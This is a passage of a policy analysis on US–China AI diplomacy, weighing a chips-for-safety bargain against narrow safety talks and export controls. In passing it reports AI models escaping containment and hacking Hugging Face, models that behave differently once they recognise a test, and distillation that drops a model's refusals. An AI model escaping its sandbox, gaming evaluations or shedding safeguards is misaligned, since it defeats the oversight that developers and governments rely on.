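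In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (July 2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, went further. He wanted Trump to negotiate an end to the race for superintelligence and to dismiss the hawks who objected, just as Trump had dismissed those who wanted endless confrontation with Iran. There was a war in Iran by the following spring, which weakens that comparison.

President Richard Nixon's anti-communist record protected him from charges of weakness when he went to Beijing in 1972. The conservative site RedState applied this precedent to Trump in *The Essex Files* (2026). The Atlantic's *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* gave a far less favorable account of Trump's trip but suggested that Republican hawks would have treated a Democrat who did the same quite differently. Some hawks have also become more open to an agreement with China. Nonzero's *The coming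 US-China rapprochement* quotes one, a podcast host, who now thinks a treaty will have to be considered.

The public seems to favour a deal, at least in general terms. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) cites a poll in which 77% supported a deal with China to stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9% opposed it. Salvador works at the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, so the article also suggests that a deal has some support among Trump's allies. But the poll question described a benefit of a deal without mentioning what the US would give up in return. Support might be much lower if the question had mentioned selling China better chips.

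None of these writers proposes offering China chips in return for a deal. Hausenloy would put location trackers on all chips and, if necessary, threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the agreement. Beall thinks Trump has the leverage for a deal but wants the US to tighten export controls while the two sides cooperate on a few shared dangers. Trump may well be freer than his predecessors to sign a deal with Xi, but that freedom could produce a different kind of deal from the one Mallaby had in mind.

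Congress could also limit a bargain that includes chips. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills, according to Chatham House. If Congress wrote the controls into law, Trump could no longer offer to lift them on his own.

### What the non-proliferation treaty traded

Mallaby's model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In the IAEA's *Text of the NPT* (1985), Article I commits states with nuclear weapons not to transfer them to anyone. States without them promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept international inspections. In return, according to To Vima, they get cooperation on civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

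| In the NPT | Nearest equivalent in an AI pact |
|---|---|
| Nuclear states do not transfer weapons | The US and China stop the release of dangerous open-weight models |
| Other states do not build weapons | Other countries accept the same rules on release |
| Other states get civilian nuclear technology | Other countries get access to AI, with their own kill switch |
| Inspectors track nuclear material | Inspectors track chips, which reveal little about their use |
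| All parties negotiate towards disarmament | Possible US–China arms limits, which Mallaby mentions only in passing |
| No equivalent | The US eases chip controls on China |

The last row matters most because Washington and Moscow did not offer each other concessions to join the NPT. They accepted the same restriction because neither wanted more nuclear states, and the benefits went to the countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Chip relief for China would be more like selling the Soviet Union enrichment equipment to secure its signature. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for two rivals acting together against the spread of a weapon and for rewarding third countries that cooperate, but not for one rival offering the other concessions to join.

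AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter for enforcement. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar plan built around the United States and its allies, with AI chips in the role of highly enriched uranium. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because chips have a far wider range of harmless uses. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told Mallaby that it would be hard to define what a treaty forbids, because harmless and dangerous uses of AI are harder to tell apart than a civilian reactor and a bomb.

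Nuclear material also stays scarce, and no design lets a terrorist build a bomb without it, whereas AI capabilities get cheaper. McGuire worries about the day when a small open model on an ordinary computer can do what now requires a frontier model. Controlling large data centres would then no longer be enough. Unlike a warhead, a published model can spread without limit, so a single breach could defeat the purpose of the pact.

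AI may be easier in one respect. By Andrade's count, perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries do all the frontier work. Mallaby argues that no third country has the chips, data centres and models to act independently, so everyone else would have to accept what Washington and Beijing agreed. This seems right for new frontier models but less convincing for models that are already public, which other developers can keep improving without permission.

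The comparison may also be a poor way to persuade Beijing. China did not join the NPT until 1992, and McGuire says that it sees arms control as a tool the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. When Beall mentioned in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, his counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

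### How linking the issues could help

Even without a precedent, linking chips and safety in one deal might make sense. In bargaining theory, two deals that would each fail alone can succeed together because governments value the same concession differently. If each side gives up something that matters more to the other than to itself, both can come out ahead.

Suppose we could score each outcome in points. The numbers here are invented.

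| Deal | Value to the US | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pact alone | +6 | −2 |
| Chip relief alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

China turns down a safety pact that comes without chip relief, because its companies would lose the freedom to give away their best models, and it considers that loss greater than the benefit of being somewhat safer from terrorists. The US refuses to grant chip relief alone, because it would strengthen a rival and get nothing in return. Combining the two deals leaves each side 3 points better off.

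This works only if the US gains more from the pact than it loses by giving China access to the chips, and China gains more from the chips than it loses by accepting the pact. If the controls achieve little, as Mallaby claims, the US loses less by easing them, but China also gains less. If China valued relief from the controls at 1 point instead of 5, the package would leave it a point worse off and it would refuse.

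A wider settlement lets negotiators add concessions that could make a deal worthwhile for both sides. Suppose the US counted chip relief as a loss of 7. Exchanging chips for safety would then be worth −1 to it, and the deal would fail. But if China added a guarantee on rare earths, worth +2 to the US and a loss of 1 to China, the totals would become +1 for the US and +2 for China. This is the best argument for a broad bargain over a simple exchange of chips for safety. Washington and Beijing already handle AI and trade at the same summits, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) illustrates, though nobody has shown that either accepted one in exchange for the other. But each extra issue is another possible source of conflict, and a dispute over rare earths could then bring down the safety pact.

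### When the package fails

Whether the US should score the harm from chip relief at 3 or at 7 depends largely on how soon AI becomes extremely powerful. If that is decades away, a few more chips for China make little difference. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended looser controls on this ground, arguing that progress had reached a plateau. That premise no longer holds. McGuire estimates that AI's hacking ability is doubling every four months. By the Brookings reasoning, chip relief would therefore do more harm now, perhaps enough to make the bargain a bad one for the US. But the same progress makes the pact more valuable, so the US might score it at 10 instead of 6. Supporters and critics of the bargain can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same advance in AI.

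The example also assumes that both sides keep their word. Suppose the US delivers the chips first and China keeps its promise with probability *p*. The US loses 3 points by delivering the chips and gets 6 only if China complies, so its expected gain is 6*p* − 3. This is positive only if China is more likely than not to comply. If the US would lose 5 points by delivering the chips, the probability must exceed five in six. McGuire, who thinks China has little willingness to keep such commitments, would refuse in either case.

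China has a reason to cheat in this example, because if it takes the chips and breaks the promise, it keeps all 5 points instead of 3. The US could cheat too, by stopping the licences once China had closed its models. If China complies first and expects the chips with probability *q*, its expected gain is 5*q* − 2, so it needs at least a 40% chance of delivery to break even. Chatham House calls recent US chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and Beijing may well estimate that chance to be lower than Washington would like.

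Washington would have less recourse than Beijing if the other side cheated. Chinese companies can go back to releasing open models if Washington stops the licences, but Washington cannot get the chips back if Beijing breaks its promise. O'Keefe raises this problem with his own plan, under which a state might leave the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as chips or model weights.

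### Delivering in stages

An obvious remedy is for the US to hand over the chips a few at a time. If the exchange in the example is split into six equal rounds, the US gives up half a point of chips and gets one point of safety in each. If China cheats in the first round, the US stops delivering and loses only half a point instead of three.

Stages also give China a reason to comply. Cheating in any round saves it a third of a point but loses it the half point it would have gained in each later round, so China does better by complying as long as it expects at least one more round. In the last round it has no later gains to lose, so it has a reason to cheat. If both sides can foresee that round, the US will refuse to deliver in it. The round before then becomes the last one that counts, and the same reasoning can undo the whole deal. The two sides can avoid this by not setting a final round.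 An open-ended deal works fairly well for chips, because they go out of date and buyers keep needing new ones, but badly for chipmaking tools, because a machine delivered once can go on producing chips for years.

Washington could also rent out computing power instead of selling chips. McGuire noted in the debate that an American cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while a halt to chip exports takes a few years to have an effect. Mallaby doubted that providers could tell which accounts were Chinese, but a deal could require customers to identify themselves. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering tightly controlled access to Mythos in return for Chinese restraint, and Washington could withdraw that too. Beijing might not accept either arrangement, because it would have to rely on access that the United States could cut off. It has been reluctant to let its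 companies buy even H200 chips, which they would own.

Making the exchange in stages protects the US's chips better than its safety. If a Chinese lab released the weights of a Mythos-level model in the fifth round, the US would lose only half a point of chips in that round, but the release would undo the safety gained in the previous four. Washington would know immediately, because open-weight releases are public, whereas it might never find out about a model that was secretly stolen or sold. The exchange would therefore be safer if it began with promises that would do limited damage if broken, such as sharing test results, and left open weights until both sides had kept their word for some time. But Mallaby thinks open weights are the urgent part, and given the gap he assumes between US and Chinese labs, a Chinese lab could match Mythos long before the exchange reached open weights.

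## The case for narrow AI talks kept apart from trade

Most of the problems with Mallaby's bargain come from the chips. Washington could not get them back, and each side would have a reason to cheat over them. Several analysts at American think tanks would keep chips out of the AI talks. They want officials and technical experts to discuss a few dangers that worry both countries, while the leaders bargain separately over tariffs, rare earths and chip controls.

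### Why Carnegie's analysts refuse the trade

Singer made this case on 13 May 2026, the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing. He thought new talks could succeed where Geneva had failed because China had begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had built its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, in which China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The papers are better evidence of researchers' views than of officials' views, but they suggest that China would have experts to send.

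Singer rejects both trading chips for safety and a grand bargain that would relax the whole AI competition. He calls the grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable, but says little about what is wrong with either deal. His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would walk away if Chinese officials only want chips. He argues that AI safety is a difficult problem that keeps changing, so a government that works on it only as a concession to another will do it badly. A tariff cut is worth as much when a government makes it grudgingly, but a grudging safety test may be worth nothing, because a developer can choose an easy test and report that its model passed.

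This is a good argument against rewarding China for effort, but a weaker one against rewarding it for a single visible act, such as the halt to dangerous open-weight releases that Mallaby wants.

Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the talks help both do it better. They also let each side see what the other is doing. A government that knows nothing about its rival's testing will probably assume the rival is skipping tests to win the race. Sheehan does not expect the Americans to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk.

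Singer would start with methods of testing models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release.

### Rules for the talks

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that officials in such a dialogue meet regularly to exchange research and best practice, not to negotiate. Neither side would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. The agenda would at first cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and failures such as defective code that could wreck critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built some confidence.

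They would model any shared statement on the November 2024 one about nuclear weapons. They argue that both governments already wanted to keep humans in control of the weapons and negotiated only when and how to announce it. If so, the precedent is a little discouraging, since even negotiating the announcement took more than a year.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep three subjects off the table:

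- **US chip controls.** Even McGuire, who wants tighter controls, agrees that the AI talks should not cover them.
- **Chinese access to American models.** Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos, and the authors consider the idea politically impossible in Washington.
- **Pressure on China to restrict its open models.** Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry under cover of safety.

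The third exclusion is the most damaging because it removes from the talks the danger that Mallaby considers most urgent. The two sides could still discuss how to make open models more secure, but the paper describes that as an unsolved technical problem.

They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid the mismatch they see in Geneva. That may be hard to arrange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks, and that several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake in the subject. Washington's evaluation process, which dates from a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary and incomplete. Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI companies, which know the models best but have their own interests to protect.

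Regular meetings might be useful even if the early ones achieve little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, says that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The history of permissive action links, devices that help a government keep control of its nuclear weapons, offers some support for this. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that earlier contact between the two countries' experts made this possible, and that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and governments that get on well enough to meet may also be more willing to share. But the meetings take few resources, so even a modest benefit would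 justify them.

### What each side could share

Sharing a safety technique can also help a rival build a better model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) focuses on whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. Officials would do well to ask the same questions about anything they propose to share.

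Test methods are the obvious place to start. A government could explain which dangers it tests for, how often it repeats a test and who checks the result. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan suggested two further topics at a Brookings event in October. One was how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognises a test. The other was how to build a sandbox, a closed environment for running a model safely, that the model can't escape. Sandboxes look like an especially good topic, since improving them doesn't make a model more capable. The American escapes in July showed both governments that containment can fail in practice.

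Incident reports carry more risk, but officials can limit it by choosing what goes into them. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, proposed at the same event that the two sides begin with "selective sharing", discussing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested a suitable first case, in which American officials would brief the Chinese on how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then take questions. The briefing could cover how the models got out and how the company stopped them, without identifying any unfixed software flaws. China has experience to offer in return. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

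The third kind of exchange concerns safeguards against misuse. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a May 2026 interview, Chan proposed sharing examples of what attackers type into models, what they seem to want and how they behave. If a gang moved from an American model to a Chinese one, the Chinese developer would be more likely to recognise it. Chan also wanted common but nonbinding guidelines, so that attackers could not pick the country with the less restrictive models.

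Some of this conflicts with Singer's advice that neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data. Sharing a prompt that failed to get past a model's safeguards is probably harmless, but sharing one that worked would help attackers. Companies could describe the general method first and share the prompt only after they had fixed the weakness. This would not protect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

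The Center for American Progress would go much further and have both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It thinks this could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the methods into open models that people use worldwide. Chinese models seem to have room for improvement. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

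RAND is more cautious about technical research. Developers can use human ratings to teach a model either respect for freedom or Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has also, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical matters.

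### When a safety test teaches hacking

RAND also points out that developers can use a test of hacking ability to train that ability. Suppose an American lab has built a replica of a bank's computer network. An attack on it takes 20 steps, from the first break-in to the transfer of money, and a program records how many steps a model completes. The US delegation could choose how much of this to disclose.

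| What the US discloses | How it helps Chinese safety | What else China gains |
|---|---|---|
| The lab tests for attacks on banks | Identifies a danger to test for | Almost nothing |
| The method: 20 steps, 100 attempts, average score | Helps Chinese labs design their own test | Very little |
| The result: the best model averages 14 steps | Shows how urgent the danger is | An estimate of American capability |
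| The replica network and scoring program | Provides a ready-made test | A place to train models to hack |
| Full records of successful attacks | Shows defenders what to look for | Instructions for the attack |

The third row is the first to reveal capability, because Beijing could learn from the score what American models can do. The fourth row is worse, because it would help China build the capability itself. Developers commonly train a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt automatically and adjusting the model to make the more successful behaviour more likely. The package supplies both the task, which is the replica network, and the program that scores the attempts. A Chinese lab could use it unchanged to train a model that completes six steps until it completes 14.

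The US delegation could safely stop at the second row. It might also say whether the result was high enough to make the lab restrict the model's release, which would convey the urgency without giving the exact score.

Sheehan offers a rule of thumb for harder cases. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he says, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The method in the second row would pass that test easily, but the replica network probably would not. Nobody can yet measure safety precisely enough to say that a model is 25% safer, so officials would have to rely on judgement.

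Even a pure safety improvement could backfire if it encouraged the other side to use AI more. RAND compares this to giving a driver better brakes, and notes that American officials kept permissive action links from Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to hold them at higher readiness. Suppose a shared safeguard made a military AI system 25% less likely to fail per use, and an army responded by using it 50% more. Total failures would rise by 12.5% (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). The safeguard would reduce failures only if use grew by less than a third.

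RAND accepts part of the objection that secrecy is pointless because Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if progress speeds up. Progress has sped up since then, which makes each month of delay more valuable. But Chinese models have also come closer to American ones, so Washington probably has fewer secrets left to protect.

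### Why Beijing might keep coming

If Washington offers no concessions, Beijing may see no reason to stay in the talks, or it may stay and do nothing. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that some American sceptics expect China to give up very little in direct talks. Kimmel adds that either government might want talks only to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

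Supporters of narrow talks reply that China needs protection too. "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection," said Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, in Zhu (2026), *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. According to Lee, they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telecoms and infrastructure exposed. The Center for American Progress adds that the Party probably fears a model rushed out by an American lab more than anything Chinese labs might build.

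These are good reasons for Beijing to listen, but not to reveal much about its own models. Lee's point is also hard to reconcile with MacCarthy and Schonander's rules. If China's main worry is that it cannot use the best American models to defend itself, a dialogue that excludes access to them would not address that worry. Triolo told DigiChina that Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses.

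The US may be able to help China without giving it the models. Suppose Mythos found a flaw in open-source software that both American banks and Chinese telecoms companies use. American experts could help the software's maintainers fix it, which would make both countries safer. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six experts involved in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible topics for a dialogue. The former officials rated only two as more than 50% feasible, nuclear risk and using new models to fix open-source software. The poll was very small, and most of the 13 respondents were Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had taken part in real talks with China and were more pessimistic than the experts.

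China attended the New York talks without getting relief from the chip controls, but one meeting doesn't show that it will keep attending. Keeping chips off the agenda also can't protect the talks from disputes elsewhere. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. It could also suspend the AI Dialogue over Taiwan, or over a new chip rule that the delegations had never discussed.

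### How separate the September talks were

Bessent's plans for New York partly followed this approach. He told Axios that the two sides would discuss shared risks, how to avoid a split between their AI systems, and open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). He did not list chip controls. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) described another narrow aim, cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks.

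Trade negotiators ran the AI session, so its setting was much less separate from trade than its subject matter was. Curi and Caputo's sources also expected a flexible agenda, so either side could probably have raised chip controls anyway.

Supporters of narrow talks can't easily avoid this problem, because the talks need the leaders' approval. Chan said in October that a "green light from the top in China" mattered even if the dialogue was limited at first. Trump and Xi gave that approval at the same summits where they bargained over trade. Chan hoped the November meeting, which neither government has confirmed, would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. He thought both were feasible.

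## The case that deal-making will give up chips and gain no safety

A president who approves AI talks at a trade summit can also offer chips there. Critics on the American right and centre-left fear that Trump will trade chips for Chinese purchases or minerals, and they expect the AI dialogue to commit China to nothing. Some also think Beijing will use the safety talks to ask for more.

### How soybeans might buy chips

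Critics start from Trump's need for results that voters can see. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an exchange among China specialists from 30 September 2025, one contributor thought the two governments were taking easy issues first partly because Trump urgently needed a "win" to show voters. A soybean order has a tonnage and a delivery date, and farmers soon notice it, but few voters would notice a looser chip control. With congressional elections due in November 2026, Trump had a reason to overvalue the orders and undervalue the controls.

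Companies that sell chips also have access to Trump. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that Nvidia and Chinese AI companies were lobbying both presidents to allow sales of more advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation to Beijing at the last minute (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*). Some of Trump's advisers wanted to leave him free to decide which chips could be exported. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports (Roll Call 2026). David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the bill "handicaps" Trump's ability to position the United States against China (ArcaMax). Sacks may not have been trying to help Nvidia, but a president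 who is free to decide on chip exports can also trade the controls away.

Beijing can use the meetings themselves as leverage. Another ChinaFile contributor argued that Chinese officials had spent months using the prospect of a Beijing summit to extract concessions. In that time, Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, hinted that it might allow a better one, and held back a $400 million arms package for Taiwan. Harding and Smith describe a similar "engagement trap", in which China always keeps another high-level meeting on the calendar and American officials avoid anything that might spoil it.

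The 2026 calendar, with meetings in May, September, November and December, fits this description well. But Washington tightened China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which the trap should have prevented. A critic could answer that Trump needed the purchases less by then because the elections were over.

Beijing may have better leverage than soybeans. A third ChinaFile contributor thought the fear of losing rare-earth licences was making the administration less willing to expand chip controls. That would be closer to giving in to a threat than to making a bad trade, and it calls for a different remedy. A president can turn down a soybean order, but car and weapons factories need rare-earth magnets, so Harding and Smith want Washington to build other sources of critical minerals quickly.

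### "Targeted dialogue, maximum pressure"

McGuire offers the most developed alternative. In a proposal that the Council on Foreign Relations published shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he advised Trump to work on the conditions for a later AI safety agreement rather than seek one in Beijing. The Council itself takes no position on policy.

He accepts that keeping AI-made biological weapons from terrorists will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind and so treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Chinese delegation's complaints in Geneva about chip controls, and repeated statements by Chinese companies and officials that the controls are the biggest constraint on China's AI.

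The Chinese delegation's complaints about chip controls in Geneva could have come from a desire for chips, but they also fit a suspicion that the US was setting a trap. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that four attendees recall the Chinese side dismissing runaway AI as almost theoretical, and it quotes Sullivan as saying that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Tighter controls would deny chips to a delegation that came for them, but would confirm the suspicion of one that feared a trap.

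McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, or widen its lead. He thinks only the last option is responsible. If American AI were far enough ahead to threaten China's security, he argues, Beijing would want limits on it and would accept limits on its own AI in return. China would also be more likely to keep its word, because it would fear that Washington could use its superior models to detect cheating and to help it retaliate.

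He estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles every four months, which is why the size of the lead matters so much to him. At that rate, an eight-month lead (two doublings) would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones at hacking, and a 24-month lead (six doublings) would make them 64 times as capable. These figures are rough because they assume that both countries progress at the same rate and that "twice as good at hacking" has a clear meaning.

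He would accept only talks limited to safety, and their main value would be to build relationships for later negotiations. Meanwhile, Washington would close the remaining routes by which China gets American computing power and stop Chinese factories from using American chipmaking technology to make AI chips.

McGuire says nobody could verify an AI agreement with China, yet his plan relies on China's fear of detection to make it comply. The two are compatible if American models would catch only some cheating. They might recognise a Chinese hacking tool in use on American networks but miss a forbidden model that never left its data centre. The risk of detection might then deter China from using such a model, but not from building it.

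It is also unclear why Washington would keep its side of such a bargain. Beijing would supposedly sign to get limits on American AI, but a country two years ahead has little reason to limit itself, and Trump already opposes strong regulation. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want no negotiation in the talks, dispute McGuire's hope for constraints on both countries.

### Smuggling and distillation

The critics also say that China is already smuggling in chips it can't legally buy. Smuggling usually needs an intermediary. For instance, a company in Southeast Asia might order Nvidia chips for its own data centre and then pass some to a Chinese customer.

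The best-known suspected case of chip diversion is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department barred it and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia from buying advanced chips without a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

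Investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024, but no charges had been made public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The site also summarises a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, saying a senior Commerce official had given permission. If true, this would support critics' worry about the access chip sellers have to the government, but the account comes mostly from unnamed officials, and the department says it acted "strictly by the book".

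On 19 November Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored the January bill, published records of licence applications by Nvidia and its rival AMD to sell chips to China. Nvidia proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of the sales, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). An application cannot show where a chip ended up, so the records do not prove smuggling. On the same day Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that chips had reached Chinese institutions under sanctions.

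In distillation, a developer sends a rival's stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all complained that Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do this without permission, and in April 2026 the White House announced measures against it, The Star reported.

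American companies also say the resulting models have fewer safeguards. This could easily happen, because a developer can keep the useful answers and leave out the refusals. A model might then learn a good deal of biology from an American model without learning which questions to refuse. But the American companies compete with the developers they accuse and would gain from restrictions on them.

Distillation also weakens the case for relying on chip controls. A developer still needs chips to train the copy, but it avoids much of the computing needed to find out what works. The further ahead American models are, the more a developer can learn from them. McGuire's 24-month lead would therefore require much better protection of American models as well as fewer chips in China.

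McGuire treats smuggling and distillation as part of a campaign by Beijing to steal American technology. Both are good reasons to enforce the controls, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing would break a safety agreement, because China never agreed to the American rules that the companies involved are accused of evading.

### Disagreements among the hawks

The critics agree that China should not get better chips, but they disagree about what Beijing wants. McGuire thinks it wants American chips badly enough to use safety talks to get them. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security institute, argued nearly the opposite in the New York Post's *Trump and Xi call truce for now* (2025). He wrote that Chinese leaders avoided any serious discussion of technology controls at Busan because they did not want to depend on American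 AI and Xi did not want to reveal China's weaknesses by asking for chips.

After the Beijing summit, Burnham noted in FDD's *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) that Beijing was still blocking H200 sales, which Washington had by then approved for ten Chinese companies. If he is right, Beijing wasn't offering to buy soybeans in exchange for these chips, and the Trump administration was pushing them on a reluctant buyer. Burnham still wants stronger controls. A ChinaFile contributor suggested an explanation that could reconcile Beijing's refusal with the case for controls, which is that China might be rejecting weaker chips to hold out for much more powerful ones.

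They also differ on how much Trump should bargain. Harding and Smith regard tariff rates, visas and farm purchases as fair subjects for a deal, and the best American technology as off limits. After the summit, Harding (2026) judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that Trump had kept to that line, securing Chinese promises to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year without compromising national security. Because Harding is a hawk, this judgment counts against the claim that the United States must give up chips to get Chinese purchases. However, Harding relied on a White House fact sheet for the purchases, and two days before its release Burnham had pointed out that the Chinese account of the summit confirmed no specific orders.

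The centre-left think tank Third Way is stricter and would not use access to technology as a bargaining tool at all. One ChinaFile contributor instead wanted more bargaining, and contrasted the pursuit of quick wins with the "Phase One" trade deal of Trump's first term, which included more than 50 pages of commitments on subjects such as technology transfer and intellectual property.

The last ChinaFile contributor makes the best argument against a large technology bargain. China would probably ask the US to relax export controls on chips and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory Huawei needs to make its own AI chips. Relaxing the memory controls would help Huawei replace Nvidia in China, defeating the administration's aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. As of September 2025, China had offered nothing of similar strategic value. China would also be unlikely to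 trust such a deal enough to stop building its own industry, so the US could give up the controls and still lose the Chinese market.

### Would pressure keep China away?

In a May 2026 memo described by Domino Theory, Anthropic argued for tighter controls on safety grounds. If Chinese models caught up, the company said, developers in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

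Triolo was replying to this memo when he warned that denying China technology would make safety talks harder. He complained that the memo did not explain how deeper talks would continue under such a policy, and he objected to publicly attributing China's progress to theft and loopholes.

Supporters of pressure reply that Beijing negotiates because of an American lead, as Bessent said in May. Beall argued in Townhall that the Geneva talks failed because Washington had no leverage, and that it had gained leverage by 2026. But the chip controls had been in force for 19 months when the Geneva talks took place, so if Washington lacked leverage then, chip controls alone do not provide it.

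Triolo and his opponents may both be partly right. Worry about American models might bring Chinese officials to the talks, but they would say very little if they believed anything they revealed about Chinese models would shape the next export rule.

### Bad policy, or the price of talks

Critics often fail to separate the claim that giving China better chips is bad policy from the claim that talks with China cause it, though the first could be true without the second. In January Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). He may have been right about the danger, but Trump approved H200 sales five months before the two governments agreed to start AI talks, so safety talks are unlikely to have caused that decision.

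The chip sales also have explanations other than deal-making. Nvidia lobbied for them, and the US government was to get 25% of the revenue, as Harding and Smith note. A ChinaFile contributor wrote that some officials also believed selling chips would keep China "addicted" to American technology. An administration with these motives might have approved the sales even if Trump had never planned to meet Xi.

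The summits could still have played a part, even if the safety talks did not. MLex reported that chip controls were "notably absent" from the Beijing summit, while Trump said afterwards that the H200 "did come up" and that "something could happen on that", according to The Star. Both accounts can be true, since Washington had already allowed the sales and the open question was whether Beijing would let its companies buy. But Trump's account means that the presidents discussed chips and AI guardrails at the same summit, which is the situation the critics fear. It doesn't show that one was traded for the other.

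The Washington summit in September doesn't seem to have produced a good deal either. Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in the Council's *Media Briefing* (2026) that the purchases were fewer and the AI dialogue "thinner" than expected. He added that, unusually, the summit ended before negotiators had settled the economic terms. If Trump was offering chips at that point, he was getting little trade or safety in return.

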